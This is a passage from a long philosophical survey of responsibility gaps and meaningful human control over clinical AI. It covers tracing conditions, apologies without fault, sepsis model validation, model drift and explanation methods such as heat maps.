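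If the managers set the software to move easy cases up the list to improve their figures, the queue could still be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to her reasons, so she is in control and to blame. The managers would likewise be answerable for the queue, but their control would not make it a good one. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) warn of a "labelling gap", in which people justify using a system by calling it controlled and never ask whether it is right to use it.

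It is also possible that nobody meets the tracing condition. The makers may know about the lactate orders but assume any mistakes are the nurses' business. The nurses may know families will hold them to account but believe the score measures how ill a patient is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders and concede that it leaves a responsibility gap.

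The hospital could close this gap by putting a senior emergency doctor in charge of the software. She would test it on the hospital's own patients, learn where it fails, tell the nurses when to overrule it, and accept that families may hold her accountable. She would meet the tracing condition even if she was asleep at home when the man with sepsis arrived.

### Turning the conditions into a design

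In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that engineers could aim for. Their examples are self-driving cars and software that scores job applicants, but the properties apply fairly easily to a hospital too.

The first is an explicit statement of where the system may operate. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather that a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify where it ought to operate as well, because a tool can do things it isn't meant for, as a hammer can injure people. The makers of the triage software might state that it can rank adults in an emergency department but that nobody should use it to decide whom to send home. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the moral limits will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify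 them.

Next, the people and the software need compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous when the driver believes the car is in charge but its software operates as if the driver were. The nurses who mistake a prediction about intensive care for a measure of illness have a similar problem.

The third property is that people should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over (ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility). A hospital breaks this rule if it holds nurses responsible for the ranking but gives them no time to check it or no permission to change it. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* similarly argues that software requiring a doctor's review should not demand more than the doctor is capable of.

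Finally, the system's actions and people's decisions should be linked in both directions. Whoever makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should later be able to find the decisions that led to a given result. This requires records of who chose the training data, who set the thresholds and who approved the system for use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that this may be more than the original tracing condition requires. It would help the family of the man with sepsis, because it is of little use to them that someone had the necessary understanding if nobody can find out who.

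### How much control people should want

Sven Nyholm, one of the philosophers who devised the case of the deferential radiologist, questions whether more control is always better. He argues that controlling oneself is good but controlling another person is bad, and that some humanoid robots might be persons or at least represent them. Losing control of such a robot could be unsafe, but having complete control over it would be, or would represent, having complete control over a person. He advises against building humanoid robots without a very strong reason.

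One reply is that people should aim for considerable control over a machine, meaning control that is extensive and robust enough for the situation, rather than complete control. If they determined everything the machine did, and exactly how, they would lose most of the benefit of having it. Considerable control is not always wrong even over other people. Parents have it over small children, and the head of a research project has it over the team, within the limits of the role.

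The dilemma hardly affects software that reads X-rays, because nobody would mistake it for a person. The reply is more useful in medicine, because it rejects a standard of control that no hospital could meet and that would defeat the purpose of buying the software. However, it leaves unclear how much control counts as considerable. The tracking condition has the same weakness, since someone still has to decide how much reliability is enough.

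In a 2023 paper, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp use guidance control to argue that we should worry about control gaps rather than responsibility gaps. Like Tigard, they deny that there are responsibility gaps, and they think any blame for a harm belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. A control gap, in their view, arises when a machine falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate and therefore poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

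A control gap is a fault in the machine, so it can exist before anyone is hurt and even when it is obvious whom to blame, whereas a responsibility gap concerns blame and arises only after a harm. The triage software has a control gap from its first day if it overlooks signs that any competent nurse would act on. The radiologist's system may have none, since it was more accurate than he was, even though a patient died. This view fits the case well, but it will not satisfy those who think a well-made machine is not all the family is owed.

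### Versions for the clinic

Hille and colleagues searched for work on meaningful human control in health published up to September 2021 and analysed 42 documents. Most of them mentioned the idea without explaining it, and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. Clinicians were by far the most common answer to who should be in control. Hille and colleagues conclude that health lacks a robust concept of meaningful human control. They recommend asking separately who makes control possible, who exercises it and who checks that it works.

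Braun, Hummel and colleagues (2020), in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, explain that decision-support software is tempting because doctors have imperfect evidence and little time, and the people involved in a decision have different information. But the software also opens the explanatory gap that Lang and colleagues describe, and the more data it takes in, the less plausible it is to expect a doctor to second-guess it. The doctor must either do without a useful tool or share responsibility in a new way. Hille and colleagues quote Braun and colleagues' suggestion that patients could be "comanagers" of their data and of the processes that use it. The woman with cancer in the emergency department, for example, could have recorded in advance that she did not want intensive care, so that the software would take this into account.

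Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss how responsibility is shared, using the example of a proposed "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The digital version learns from doctors' past decisions, scores radiation, surgery and drug treatment, and lists similar earlier cases. Bleher and Braun imagine a doctor who disagrees with its recommendation of surgery but follows it because it has always been right before, and the patient is seriously harmed. This is almost the same as the deferential radiologist's case. Responsibility here is diffused, meaning that it could belong to the doctor, the hospital, the developers or others, and it is not yet settled which. A gap appears only if people manage this badly, for example if everyone waits for someone else to act, as bystanders at an accident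 sometimes do.

Bleher and Braun suggest three remedies. Designers should build in ways to monitor and control the system. Patients and staff should take part in its design and have a say in its use. Hospitals should plan for errors by giving patients somewhere to complain and have the harm acknowledged, and perhaps by arranging to share the cost. Only the first remedy is clearly about control. The third applies when control has failed, which suggests that Bleher and Braun do not think control is enough on its own.

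Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, ask what doctors themselves must do. They point out that a standard list of ten activities that trainee radiologists must master contains nothing specific about technology. They propose six additional duties:

1. Tell patients how uncertain the system's results are, including whether its accuracy figures come only from experiments.
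2. Judge whether an output is reasonable. A doctor should be suspicious, for example, if software diagnoses prostate cancer from a brain scan.
3. Know what data the system uses and how good they are.
4. Watch for a decline in one's own skills, and keep practising.
5. Remember that most systems do one task. Software that finds no prostate cancer has not shown that the patient is free of other cancers.
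6. Monitor the system's results over time, because an update or a hacker may change them.

Sand and colleagues call these responsibilities forward-looking because they are meant to prevent harm, not to assign blame for it. The duties come close to specifying what a clinician must understand to meet the tracing condition, and none requires her to know how a network reached its result. But they would not have saved the radiologist's patient. "Benign" is a reasonable output for an X-ray of a tumour, so the second duty would have given the radiologist no warning beyond the suspicion he already had. The sixth seems better suited to a hospital than to a single doctor, who sees too few cases to notice a small decline.

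*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) ties control to the purpose of medicine. It follows Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality because it exists for the good of the sick person. On this account, a clinician has to ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software can help with the first two questions, but the third takes practical wisdom and knowledge of the patient's values. Meaningful human control consists of the hospital conditions that leave clinicians free to answer the third question.

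Omeljančiuk and colleagues set five requirements. Clinicians must be able to override the software. Hospitals must not force them to follow it, even indirectly, as when a program asks for a justification only if the doctor disagrees. Clinicians must know enough about the software to judge when it is reliable. Patients must know when a clinician is using it. Clinicians must be free to choose which of the hospital's tools to use in a given case. If a tool is more accurate than doctors, doctors have a duty to consult it but not to defer to it.

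This view is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, which would allow a designer or a distant hospital official to meet the tracing condition. Omeljančiuk and colleagues place control in the meeting between clinician and patient, which appears to rule out Matthias's cancer program in a village with no doctor, however well its makers understood it. Their argument is also stronger for treatment than for diagnosis, because a dying patient's values affect whether she should have surgery but not whether her tumour is malignant. A radiologist who overrules a more accurate system about malignancy may be wrong more often.

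### Whether anyone can trace an opaque model

Critics can say that this relabels the problem. Matthias argued that nobody understands a learning machine well enough to be responsible for it, and the tracing condition requires somebody to understand the machine. If the machine is a black box, nobody meets the condition, and the responsibility gap is now called a lack of meaningful human control. Verdicchio and Perin seem to accept that nobody meets the condition in this case, since they describe black-box systems as allowing no meaningful human control.

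The best reply is that tracing requires understanding what a system can do and what may follow from using it, not how it reached a particular result. Pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for much of what they know about an aircraft. Bleher and Braun cite the philosopher Alex London, who thinks the proven accuracy of medical software matters more than whether anyone can explain it. They add that most patients take medicines without knowing how they work. Omeljančiuk and colleagues ask that clinicians using opaque image-reading software know at least how well it performed in validation, how it is known to fail and which kinds of patients were in its training data. A clinician can know all this about a locked model without being able to follow any of its calculations.

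If that is enough, the theory does more than relabel, because it distinguishes a hospital where somebody has this knowledge and accepts the responsibility from one where nobody does. The second hospital can also use it to work out what to change before a patient is harmed. Matthias treats the gap as an unavoidable result of using learning machines, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think better design, training and organisation can often prevent it.

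Opacity causes more trouble for tracking. A system is supposed to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the right reasons, but the program that recognised wolves by the snow made no mistakes on new pictures like the ones it had learned from, so testing it on such pictures would not have revealed the problem. Its makers could have caught it by showing the program a husky in the snow. Similarly, the makers of the triage software could delete the lactate orders from some records and see whether the ranking changed. They can do this without knowing how the software works internally, but, as Matthias said of neural networks, they have to think of the test.

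The tracing condition also requires people to accept responsibility for a system as well as understand it, and those who do one do not always do the other. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, doctors maintained that accountability remained with them even when they did not fully control how the systems were developed or worked. They accepted responsibility, but it is less clear that they understood the systems. A hospital could take advantage of their willingness by making them answer for software it had never taught them to judge.

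Meeting both conditions does not mean that someone is to blame for a particular error. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present them as necessary for control, and a system reliable enough to meet them will still sometimes be wrong. Suppose the radiologist's hospital had put someone in charge of its software, as the emergency department did. That person could tell the family why the hospital used the software, how often it missed cancers and why there was no second reader. The explanatory gap would remain, and if those decisions had been reasonable, the person in charge would not deserve blame for the death.

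## The view that people should take responsibility without being at fault

A hospital can have good control over its software and still harm a patient without anyone deserving blame. Some philosophers accept that this leaves a real gap in responsibility, but think the people involved can choose to fill it. Though not at fault, they would take on the duties that follow a harm, such as apologising, making amends and trying to prevent a repeat. This is called "responsibilization" in the literature.

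### Why some gaps may be welcome

The term comes from the legal scholar John Danaher, who mostly argued for less of what it describes. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* concerns choices in which two moral obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. Doctors who had to allocate ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic faced choices like this. Danaher borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who is unsure which day they got married can look it up, and the mistaken belief disappears. But someone who gives up a fellowship in New York for a holiday in Aruba may enjoy the holiday and still regret losing the fellowship. Similarly, when a doctor can save only one of two patients, the other patient's claim on her remains.

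Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which spares them distress but requires ignoring the truth. They can delegate the choice, as two farmers quarrelling over a field might go to an arbitrator, but then someone else carries the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatising material so that other people don't have to. Or they can face the choice themselves and live with the consequences, which he calls responsibilization. This develops moral character, but he warns that people who insist on it are often too quick to blame, and may punish someone for a choice that had no right answer.

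Delegating a choice to a machine is less of a burden than delegating it to a person, because machines do not suffer from having to choose. If a hospital lets software divide its budget between treatments, nobody has to agonise over the result. The relief lasts only if people don't look for someone to hold responsible afterwards, so Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome the gap in responsibility. He also thinks opacity can help, since spelling out every trade-off would put the burden back on people.

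Di Nucci would say that the managers are still responsible because they chose to delegate. Danaher replies that choosing an arbitrator can be blameless whatever the arbitrator decides, and that it is often unfair to expect anyone to bear responsibility for a tragic choice. He wants managers to show openly, before they delegate, that the choice is tragic and the system reliable. This still seems too generous to the managers. A patient whose treatment lost its funding can accept that the choice was hard and still want to know how the hospital made it.

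The argument does not extend to the deferential radiologist. He did not have to sacrifice one patient for another, and there was a right answer about the tumour, though he did not know it. Lang and colleagues borrow Danaher's term for cases like this, in which a choice that is not itself tragic has a tragic outcome.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener defends the idea that people have a "normative power" to make themselves responsible for something, meaning that they can change what they owe by declaring it. He uses promises as a model. If I promise to help a friend move house, she has a claim on my help that she may not have had before. Similarly, a radiologist who takes responsibility gives the family a claim to an explanation that they could otherwise only hope for.

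Kiener limits this power to people who helped to develop or use the system. He also limits it to answerability. People cannot become blameworthy just by declaring that they are, because blame requires fault.

Critics object that responsibility cannot come from nothing. Kiener now replies that the people involved had to answer for the harm all along. He relies on the account of answerability behind his lorry driver case, which he calls strict because it does not require fault. He supports it with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had good reason to do, they still have that reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The lorry driver had a duty to guard against hitting anyone. He cannot undo the accident, so the next best thing is to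 answer to the child's family, and he would wrong them if he dismissed the death as bad luck.

With AI, many people can be in the driver's position at once. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener thinks both of them must answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it.

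A real case might also involve dozens of engineers, testers and regulators. Nobody could hold them all answerable in practice, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. A volunteer solves this problem, because others can then fairly demand answers from that person.

This makes taking responsibility less mysterious, but it also changes what taking responsibility does. If the volunteer was already answerable, there was no gap in answerability to fill, only the practical problem of whom to ask. Kiener's (2025) book nevertheless keeps both ideas, treating strict answerability as the main one and taking responsibility as a further power.

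### The proposal for clinical AI

Lang and colleagues believe that the gap is real, and want everyone who made or used the system to help fill it. Their argument uses the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's concept of "forced supererogation". A supererogatory act is a good act that goes beyond duty, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Someone who keeps both kidneys does nothing wrong. In Cohen's cases, however, no option is merely acceptable. Acting is especially praiseworthy and failing to act is wrong, though a person who fails to act does not deserve blame. Lang and colleagues think the radiologist is in this position after his patient has been harmed.

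They then have to show that he would be wrong to refuse. Their main argument is that people choose the ignorance that comes with a black box. They use Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act that culpably worsens one's own ability to know something. A hospital that adopts an opaque system loses some insight into how diagnoses are reached and what errors to expect, while one that rejects the system is left with the biases and mistakes of human doctors. Lang and colleagues conclude that either choice leaves people culpably ignorant of something. Nobody chose the error about this tumour, but the makers and the hospital knowingly accepted a tool whose errors they could not explain.

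If people adopted the system culpably, they were at fault and there is no responsibility gap to fill. If adopting it was the right decision, as Lang and colleagues also say, it is hard to see what was culpable about it. Their argument works better without the word "culpably", because people can owe something for harm they were right to cause. Someone who breaks down a stranger's door to escape a flood does nothing wrong, but should offer to pay for the door.

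Their other argument is about character. They fear that makers who refuse responsibility will become callous about the people their products harm, and that clinicians who refuse it will start to rubber-stamp whatever the software recommends.

They divide responsibility for the four gaps according to the duties people already have. Clinicians and hospitals obtain consent and admit medical errors, so they would take the explanatory and retrospective gaps. Makers look for bugs and fix them, so they would take the anticipatory and corrective gaps.

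The radiologist would say that he had not recommended a biopsy because he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that this had caused grave harm. He had meant to spare the patient an invasive procedure but had given them false security. He would add that the patient's health was his responsibility and that he was sorry to have failed. The hospital might help compensate for the financial and medical losses, even if it did not regard the error as malpractice. The company would keep retraining the model on its errors, even if each change improved accuracy only slightly.

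Taking responsibility without being at fault would help close some gaps more than others, because accepting a duty does not make someone able to fulfil it. The radiologist still cannot explain the system's diagnosis, but he could tell patients in advance that no explanation will be available, and why he thinks the system is worth using anyway. The company cannot foresee each error, but it can look for groups of patients in whom errors are common and warn hospitals about them. The retrospective gap is the easiest to fill by choice, because people can apologise and pay compensation without understanding the network.

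### Agreeing on shares in advance

Smith, Birchley and Ives, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, also want makers and clinicians to share responsibility, but they begin with how unevenly it falls now. Companies describe the clinician as the person who decides, as an IBM consultant did when discussing Watson. If a patient is harmed, the clinician then takes the blame and so shields the company, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside. Smith and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term they take from the researcher M. C. Elish.

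"Losing Control of the Technologies We Design" uses two tests for responsibility after a harm: whether a person acted freely and whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Companies act freely, since nobody forces them to sell clinical software. Clinicians may have less freedom. A doctor could refuse to use a system, but it would be difficult if the UK's advisory body on treatments had approved it, the hospital had paid for it, her insurer expected her to use it and the patient had asked for it.

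On the second test, Smith and colleagues call the outputs of such systems "foreseeably unforeseeable". Everyone knows that some outputs will be wrong, though not which ones, and that clinicians will sometimes act on a wrong one. Warning users to check the output may therefore reduce a company's responsibility, but cannot remove it. Companies sell the software because it can find things that clinicians cannot, so they can hardly expect clinicians to catch all its mistakes.

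Smith and colleagues give the example of a system that researchers designed to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in its data, but only because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Nobody used the system on patients. If a hospital had, a doctor on a crowded ward might have followed its advice and sent an asthmatic patient home. Smith and colleagues think the company and the doctor could then share responsibility.

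This is a good example of shared responsibility, but not of responsibility without fault, because the company should have looked for such a mistake and the doctor should have known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Much of Smith and colleagues' argument implies that companies are already responsible, whether or not they accept it, which is close to the view that there is no gap. Smith and colleagues also assume that the software keeps learning in use. Most clinical products do not, but the point about foreseeable error applies to them too.

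Their most useful addition is the proposal that companies, clinicians and hospitals agree on the criteria for dividing responsibility before a system goes into use, then work out the shares after examining each incident. The company would take its share as a group, because it would be almost impossible to find out which technologist's work had led to a bad recommendation. The aim would be to compensate the patient and prevent a repeat. Clinicians from outside the company would also be able to examine the system before anyone relied on it.

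### Whether it is fair to people who did the right thing

If the system was more accurate than the radiologist, he arguably had a duty to defer to it, so it seems unfair that he should bear a burden for doing so. Lang and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply, following Cohen, that people sometimes have no comfortable option, and that the burden will be much smaller if everyone shares it.

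The first reply mostly restates the problem. The second is better, but it depends on the others taking responsibility too. If the radiologist apologises and the company stays silent, he has voluntarily made himself the crumple zone. The argument from chosen ignorance also applies least to him, since he may have had no say in whether the hospital bought the system. It would be fairer to ask more of the company and of the managers who decided to buy it.

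The proposal places a fairly modest burden on the radiologist if he only has to apologize. But a patient might treat the apology as an admission of wrongdoing and sue. Lang and colleagues answer that a tool that reduces medical errors should leave clinicians no worse off overall. That is a reasonable answer for the profession as a whole, but it does little to reassure a radiologist who has to go to court.

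### Whether anyone would volunteer

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, point out that if people take responsibility only after a harm, too few may volunteer. Lang and colleagues make this problem worse by holding that people who refuse do not deserve blame, which removes one of the usual pressures to do the right thing.

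Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", under which nobody may activate an autonomous robot until someone has publicly agreed to answer for whatever it does. Someone can then always be held responsible, and that person has a strong reason to think carefully before switching it on. They first suggested this for military commanders and now extend it to all robots.

Champagne and Tonkens want the volunteer to accept blame and punishment, but Kiener objects that nobody can fittingly blame a person who is not at fault. They reply that activating the robot is an indirect kind of fault, because the harm would not have happened if nobody had vouched for it. This resembles Calderonio's argument about the start button, with consent added. Consent makes it fairer to demand answers from the volunteer, but it does not make a careful decision careless. The proposal is also meant only for robots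 whose decisions no human controls, so it would not cover most clinical software.

Hospitals could settle who will take responsibility before a system is used, without punishing anyone. A hospital might refuse to switch on a system until the company and a named doctor had agreed in writing what each would do for a patient it harmed. Smith and colleagues think that companies have an interest in such agreements, because clinicians who carry the whole burden may refuse to use the software. But they note that companies sometimes sell products with known problems because paying legal claims is cheaper than fixing them. A large hospital would therefore do better to make the agreement a condition of purchase than to rely on a supplier's goodwill. A small clinic may not have enough bargaining power to do that.

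### What an apology can give the family

Champagne and Tonkens also argue that an apology from someone who is not to blame "wouldn't actually fix anything". Lang and colleagues disagree, though they think something would be missing if the radiologist only expressed sympathy. A doctor can sympathize with the family without accepting that he owes them anything.

Kiener asks what blame would add if people already had a fair way of making one another answer for harm. Blame could still follow if the answers revealed that someone was at fault. Otherwise, the family might still want somebody to suffer for the death, but they would have no right to that. They can fairly expect the truth, some acknowledgement that the death mattered, and help with the losses it has caused them. People who are not at fault can provide all of these.

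A more serious difficulty is that the family cannot tell from an apology whether the radiologist was at fault. A colleague who had clicked "agree" without looking at the X-ray could use the same words. The apology that Lang and colleagues suggest may even make a careful radiologist seem at fault, because a doctor who says he has failed sounds as if he is admitting a mistake. Kiener's suggestion is more accurate: the lorry driver could say that he did his best and failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. But a careless driver would probably say that too. The family therefore needs someone other than the radiologist to examine how he reached his decision, and a gracious apology might persuade them not to ask for this.

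## How far makers can predict and explain clinical AI

The rival views disagree first about whether makers have lost the control that responsibility requires. With a locked model, that depends largely on what the makers can know about its errors. Suppose a tool classifies tumours correctly in 97.5% of scans, Lang and colleagues' example figure, and hospitals run 10,000 scans through it. The maker can expect 10,000 × 0.025 = 250 errors. If every scan carries the same independent risk, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.025 × 0.975), or about 16, so the total should fall between roughly 220 and 280 about 95% of the time. The maker can therefore predict the number of errors fairly precisely without being able to tell which patients' scans will be misclassified.

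Further testing can show which patients are at higher risk. If 1,000 of the scans come from an old type of machine, and 100 of the errors are among them, the risk is 10% for those patients and about 1.7% for everyone else. The maker can then warn hospitals about the old machines, and it may find other higher-risk groups in the same way. Eventually it will run out of differences it can detect, and some patients in the safest group will still get a wrong result.

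The comparison with drugs suggests that such figures are useful, although Matthias dismisses them in a footnote as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". Lang and colleagues mention a medical dye that caused extreme reactions in 1–3% of patients in one study. We don't expect the manufacturer to predict which patients will react, but we do ask whether the risk was worth taking, whether the company looked for people at particular risk, and whether it warned hospitals to prepare for reactions. We can ask the maker of the tumour software the same questions about its 250 errors.

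This seems a sufficient reply to Matthias about the decision to sell. But the 250 patients may still have a complaint, and the reply works only if the maker knows the right rate. A drug acts on the body in much the same way in any hospital, whereas how software performs also depends on each hospital's scanners, records and staff habits.

### Performance after release

Measured performance has varied widely for the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic Systems released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Their results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical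 Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions could depend on the suspicions of the people it was supposed to warn, much as the invented triage software's did with lactate tests. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns hospitals about this general problem. A model that does well when such clues are in the record may do worse before anyone suspects a problem, when staff most need it.

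*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with static coefficients, a formula that anyone with the coefficients could read. A maker can therefore follow every step of a product's calculation and still misjudge how the product will perform.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had begun using it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site. In its own tests, Epic had measured an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so the company had predicted the model's performance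 fairly well.

A hospital could not have used that range to predict how the model would perform on its wards. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. About 41 of every 1,000 Michigan encounters that the study counted involved sepsis. With alerts at 14, the model would flag about 25 of them, along with some 160 patients without sepsis. Only 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

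These figures may overstate the model's performance. Staff were already seeing its alerts, which could have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that Wong and colleagues used to identify sepsis. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis, so any effect was probably small.

Michigan could have worked out its own threshold, but Epic would have needed Michigan's data to do so. Wong and colleagues say that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital that does this has little excuse for not knowing the tool's error rate.

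Besides measuring the rate, a hospital needs to know why it differs. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a model that did worse at four outside hospitals than in its original tests. The researchers then looked only at outside patients who resembled those the model had learned from. The gap remained larger at one hospital, which suggests that the model really was less reliable there. At the others, differences between the patients seem to explain more of the gap. A maker could respond to such differences by stating more exactly which patients the model is for.

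Models also become less accurate over time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares older models for predicting suicide risk with models trained in the same year as the patients they were tested on. With two training methods, eight-year-old models had lost more than 17% of their AUC. Models trained with a method designed to withstand change lost 2.57% on average after two years and 7.65% after eight. Those trained with another method lost 5.16% after eight years, but largely because they had been less accurate to begin with. A maker that publishes a performance figure once and never updates it will gradually mislead its customers.

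A computer can look for ageing by checking whether a model's inputs have changed, without waiting for anyone to confirm a diagnosis. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested this method on a model that classifies tumours, using 20 batches of images from two other sites. A change in the images was not a reliable sign that accuracy had fallen, because some changes push images towards the boundary between one diagnosis and another, while others leave them well away from it. Somebody still has to compare the model's results with correct diagnoses to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

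All these models produce a score or a label, so the maker at least knows what kinds of error are possible. A tumour classifier can call a malignant tumour benign or a benign one malignant. A language model can be wrong in indefinitely many ways, and it may also be inconsistent, like the system that listed four clinical trials for a patient one time and none another time. An average error rate is of little use in judging such a system unless the maker also reports how serious the errors were and how often the answer changed when someone repeated the question.

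### Changing a model without losing track of it

Makers can remedy ageing by updating the model, but this could bring back the unpredictability that locking it removed. The FDA's change control plans are meant to prevent this by letting makers agree on updates with the agency in advance. In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later change falls within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new application. Other significant changes need a new review.

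A plan can cover updates that software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals, so it can allow some of the adaptation that Matthias thought would put a machine beyond its maker's control. The maker does not need to know what the new weights will be, but it has to decide beforehand which results would be unacceptable. It controls the limits of the change but not each step, and it is responsible for choosing tests that would reveal a dangerous version. The sepsis models show that this choice can be hard, because a model's test results at one hospital may be a poor guide to how it performs at another.

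### What explanation methods deliver

A maker that can predict how often a model errs may still be unable to explain a particular error. Engineers have two main ways to make a model easier to understand, which Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, calls interpretability and explainability. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for people to follow. Many researchers expect such models to be less accurate than neural networks, especially with images, though others dispute this. Explainability means keeping the complex model and using a second method to explain its results.

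One such method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. For an X-ray, the formula might show that one dark patch raised the cancer score the most. Another method looks for a small change to the patient's data that would have reversed the result. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the result.

Mishra describes explanations from methods such as LIME as a second model's "best guesses" about the first. Boris Babic and colleagues, whose paper HealthExec summarises, add that the black box, not the simpler model, still makes the decision. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, think such explanations only move the problem, because users then need a reason to trust the explanation. Their warning is fair, but users can test an explanation to some extent. If the dark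 patch mattered, covering it should change the score.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a system, justify their decisions and make fewer mistakes when working with it. But a plausible explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing, so whether it helps must depend partly on its effect when the output is wrong.

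An explanation can sometimes expose a network's error. Researchers found that one network had classified skin lesions as melanoma because of marks doctors had drawn on the skin. A heat map that highlighted the ink would give a doctor good reason to ignore the result and show the makers what to fix.

Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, imagine a harder case, in which a heat map highlights tissue far from a suspected tumour. This might be a mistake, or the network might have detected a sign of disease that doctors do not yet know about. The map shows which data mattered but not why. Similar cases from the training data would not settle the matter, because the doctor would still have to work out whether the pattern was a coincidence. Herrmann and colleagues reasonably regard that as a research project, not a task for the treating doctor.

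The deferential radiologist might have learned even less from the heat map. If it had highlighted the tumour, he would have known that the system had used the right part of the X-ray, but not why it classed the tumour as benign.

Explanations of this kind are probably more useful to makers, who can compare thousands of them and look for patterns such as the ink, but they do not fully explain how a network works. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because they are too big for anyone to check, from systems that are opaque in principle, because nobody could identify what their parts mean. They place systems based on neural networks in both groups, and say this makes it difficult, perhaps impossible, to rule out particular kinds of behaviour.

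### Whether proven reliability is enough

Alex London, the philosopher Bleher and Braun cite, thinks doctors should not demand explanations from software when they do without them elsewhere. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it works. Like Tigard, he points out that doctors' own judgements can be opaque.

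London adds that a good explanation can be dangerous. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they had a plausible, easily explained theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore wants evidence of accuracy to come first, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if it deprives patients of accurate diagnoses.

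London applies this to the system that ranked asthmatic pneumonia patients as low-risk, which people often cite as a reason to insist on models that doctors can read. He replies that the ranking was correct as a prediction of who would die under the usual care, and wrong only as a guide to who needed intensive treatment. He concludes that people should use a system only for the exact task on which it has been tested. This is good advice, but researchers could more easily see what task the system was really performing because they could find out how it treated asthma.

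The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard, because trials test whether a drug helps the people who take it, whereas an AUC measures only how well a model sorts patients. London accepts this and asks for trials of a system's effect on patients before hospitals adopt it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether it saved lives, and they say this still needs study.

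*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* offers a practical reply to the charge of lethal prejudice. It argues that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate systems they cannot understand. An accurate system cannot save patients if nobody uses it. But this reply depends on clinicians' preferences, which good evidence or training might change.

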